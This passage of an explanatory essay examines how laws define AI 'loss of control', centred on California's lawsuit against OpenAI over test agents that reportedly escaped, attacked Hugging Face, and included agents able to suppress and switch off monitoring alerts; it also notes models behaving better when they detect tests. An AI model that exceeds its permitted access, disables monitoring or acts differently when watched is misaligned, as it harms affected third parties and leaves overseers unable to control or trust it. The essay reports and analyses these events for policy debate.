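Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model could be more harmful than a larger one, but it lets a developer know before training begins whether the law will apply. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider whether developers can know this in advance when it reviews some of the law's main definitions each year, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Deutsch's definition of AGI would fall far short of that standard, because he denies that any test for disobedience could work.

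### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* complains that press reports and OpenAI's own statements "have evoked science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". Bonta's alternative account makes the company responsible:

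1. OpenAI knew that its models often take destructive and deceptive actions "to complete their assigned tasks".
2. It deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested experimental models.
3. It ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out.
4. It had assured the public that such testing was under strict control.
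5. The attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable", and the assurances were misleading.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the agents had goals of their own. Bonta could make the same case even if they had wanted to be free, provided that OpenAI knew they might act that way.

The complaint also describes the models as unpredictable, which is compatible with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. The owner of a dog with a history of biting can foresee that it will bite somebody if the gate is open, even without knowing whom or when. OpenAI may not have been able to foresee that agents would pick Hugging Face, but Bonta needs to show only that it should have expected some attack of this kind.

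The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than AI agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies Bonta wants: court orders to stop the practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The suit names two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but OpenAI probably has most reason to worry about the court orders and the surrender of profits.

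The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Such counts depend on what qualifies as losing control. The seven-part Hawley-Blumenthal list would probably produce a higher count than SB 53, which requires developers to report an incident only if it involves death, injury, catastrophic damage to property or a serious deception.

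In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's incidents lend this some support. The point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than anyone else's, but it helps less on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every laboratory recognises. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

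Bonta's objection to science fiction hasn't changed the vocabulary much. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) still uses "rogue" in its headline, though in quotation marks and above a summary that blames the company's lack of safeguards. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta rejects the idea of a machine revolt but accepts that people could lose control of machines, and these positions are consistent.

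### Winning superintelligence or escaping it

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Donald Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. A country can benefit from winning superintelligence only if the system does what the country wants, so Trump is assuming that it will obey. Sanders assumes that nobody will be able to control it. They disagree about regulation partly because of these opposite assumptions, neither of which is part of the usual meaning of "superintelligence".

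Other officials dismiss the fear of revolt and point to a different danger. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that he worried about George Orwell's "1984", not "The Terminator", meaning AI that distorts information to serve those in power. In that scenario the AI obeys, but the wrong people control it. That is a reason to regulate who controls AI and how, though Sacks generally argued for less regulation.

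Critics on the left have made a related complaint for years. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that AI's harms come from what people and companies do. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power. Bonta applies the same reasoning to machines that did act without anyone's approval. The critics' warning about distraction is harder to confirm, since most Americans who fear extinction by technology also worry about misinformation.

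The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute published in October 2025, is meant to be neutral about what the machines would want. It defines superintelligence by ability, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". In March, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted these words among its reasons for a moratorium on new AI data centres.

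The statement makes control a condition for lifting the ban, which a machine could meet if it were shown to be controllable. The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill mentions no such exception to its permanent ban. The statement leaves much unspecified, including who would judge the consensus and how to measure public support. Its ban is also narrower than the bill's, since it would allow machines that only match human abilities.

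### Capability without agency

Bengio has also made a technical proposal that challenges these definitions. He and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in 2025, and he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what it observed, and another would use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. If asked how a disease spreads, it would estimate how likely each explanation was, without running experiments of its own.

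Bengio also suggests using such a system to guard agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The guard wouldn't need a drive to protect people, whereas LeCun's guardrails depend on building the right drives into the agent itself.

If Bengio is right, agency is a large part of the danger, and developers can leave it out without giving up intelligence. A law based on ability alone would then prohibit one of the safer designs. A Scientist AI that reasoned as well as people across a broad range of subjects, but couldn't operate autonomously or modify itself, would meet the Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence but not the Hawley-Blumenthal one.

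Bill drafters can reasonably reply that capability is easy to turn into agency. Somebody could ask the Scientist AI which action was most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could run that loop thousands of times a day. Both bills use the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which seems well suited to this case. Even without the loop, a system that honestly answered any question about viruses would be dangerous if malicious people used it. Bengio's design addresses the risk that a system pursues harmful goals of its own, and leaves misuse to other safeguards.

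### Whether the law should name loss of control

The main reason for laws to name loss of control explicitly is that other rules are likely to miss it. Laws against misuse apply to people who meant to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Rules about weapons or cyberattacks cover particular kinds of damage, but a model that quietly disables its own monitoring may do no damage until much later. Boone reports that Bonta alleged OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A duty to report such behaviour would warn officials while they could still act.

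Naming loss of control as a risk also makes developers examine their own use of models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have helped.

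The first argument against using "loss of control" in law is that the term is vague. It can include a programming error, a justified refusal and the end of human government, so a law that relied on it would be hard to enforce fairly. If a developer reported every instance, the serious ones could be hard to find among the rest. California's suit suggests that older laws may be able to handle some of these cases without the term, but that will be clearer when a court has ruled.

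The phrase "loss of control" may also make excuses easier. "We lost control of the model" suggests that the company suffered an accident, when it may have removed the safeguards itself. The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm, and a company could try to present its own model's behaviour as such a factor. The clause only preserves the right to make the argument, and a judge might quickly reject it, but a law that described models as rebelling would make it sound more reasonable.

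Legislators can meet most of these objections through drafting. The EU code's wording is a good model because it describes people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the system. An inspector can check for that by giving an order, changing a setting or pressing the off switch, preferably unannounced, since models sometimes behave better when they detect a test. No comparable check exists for whether the system wanted to disobey. A statute can also require developers to keep the ability to do these things, so that losing control breaches their duty and can't serve as a defence.
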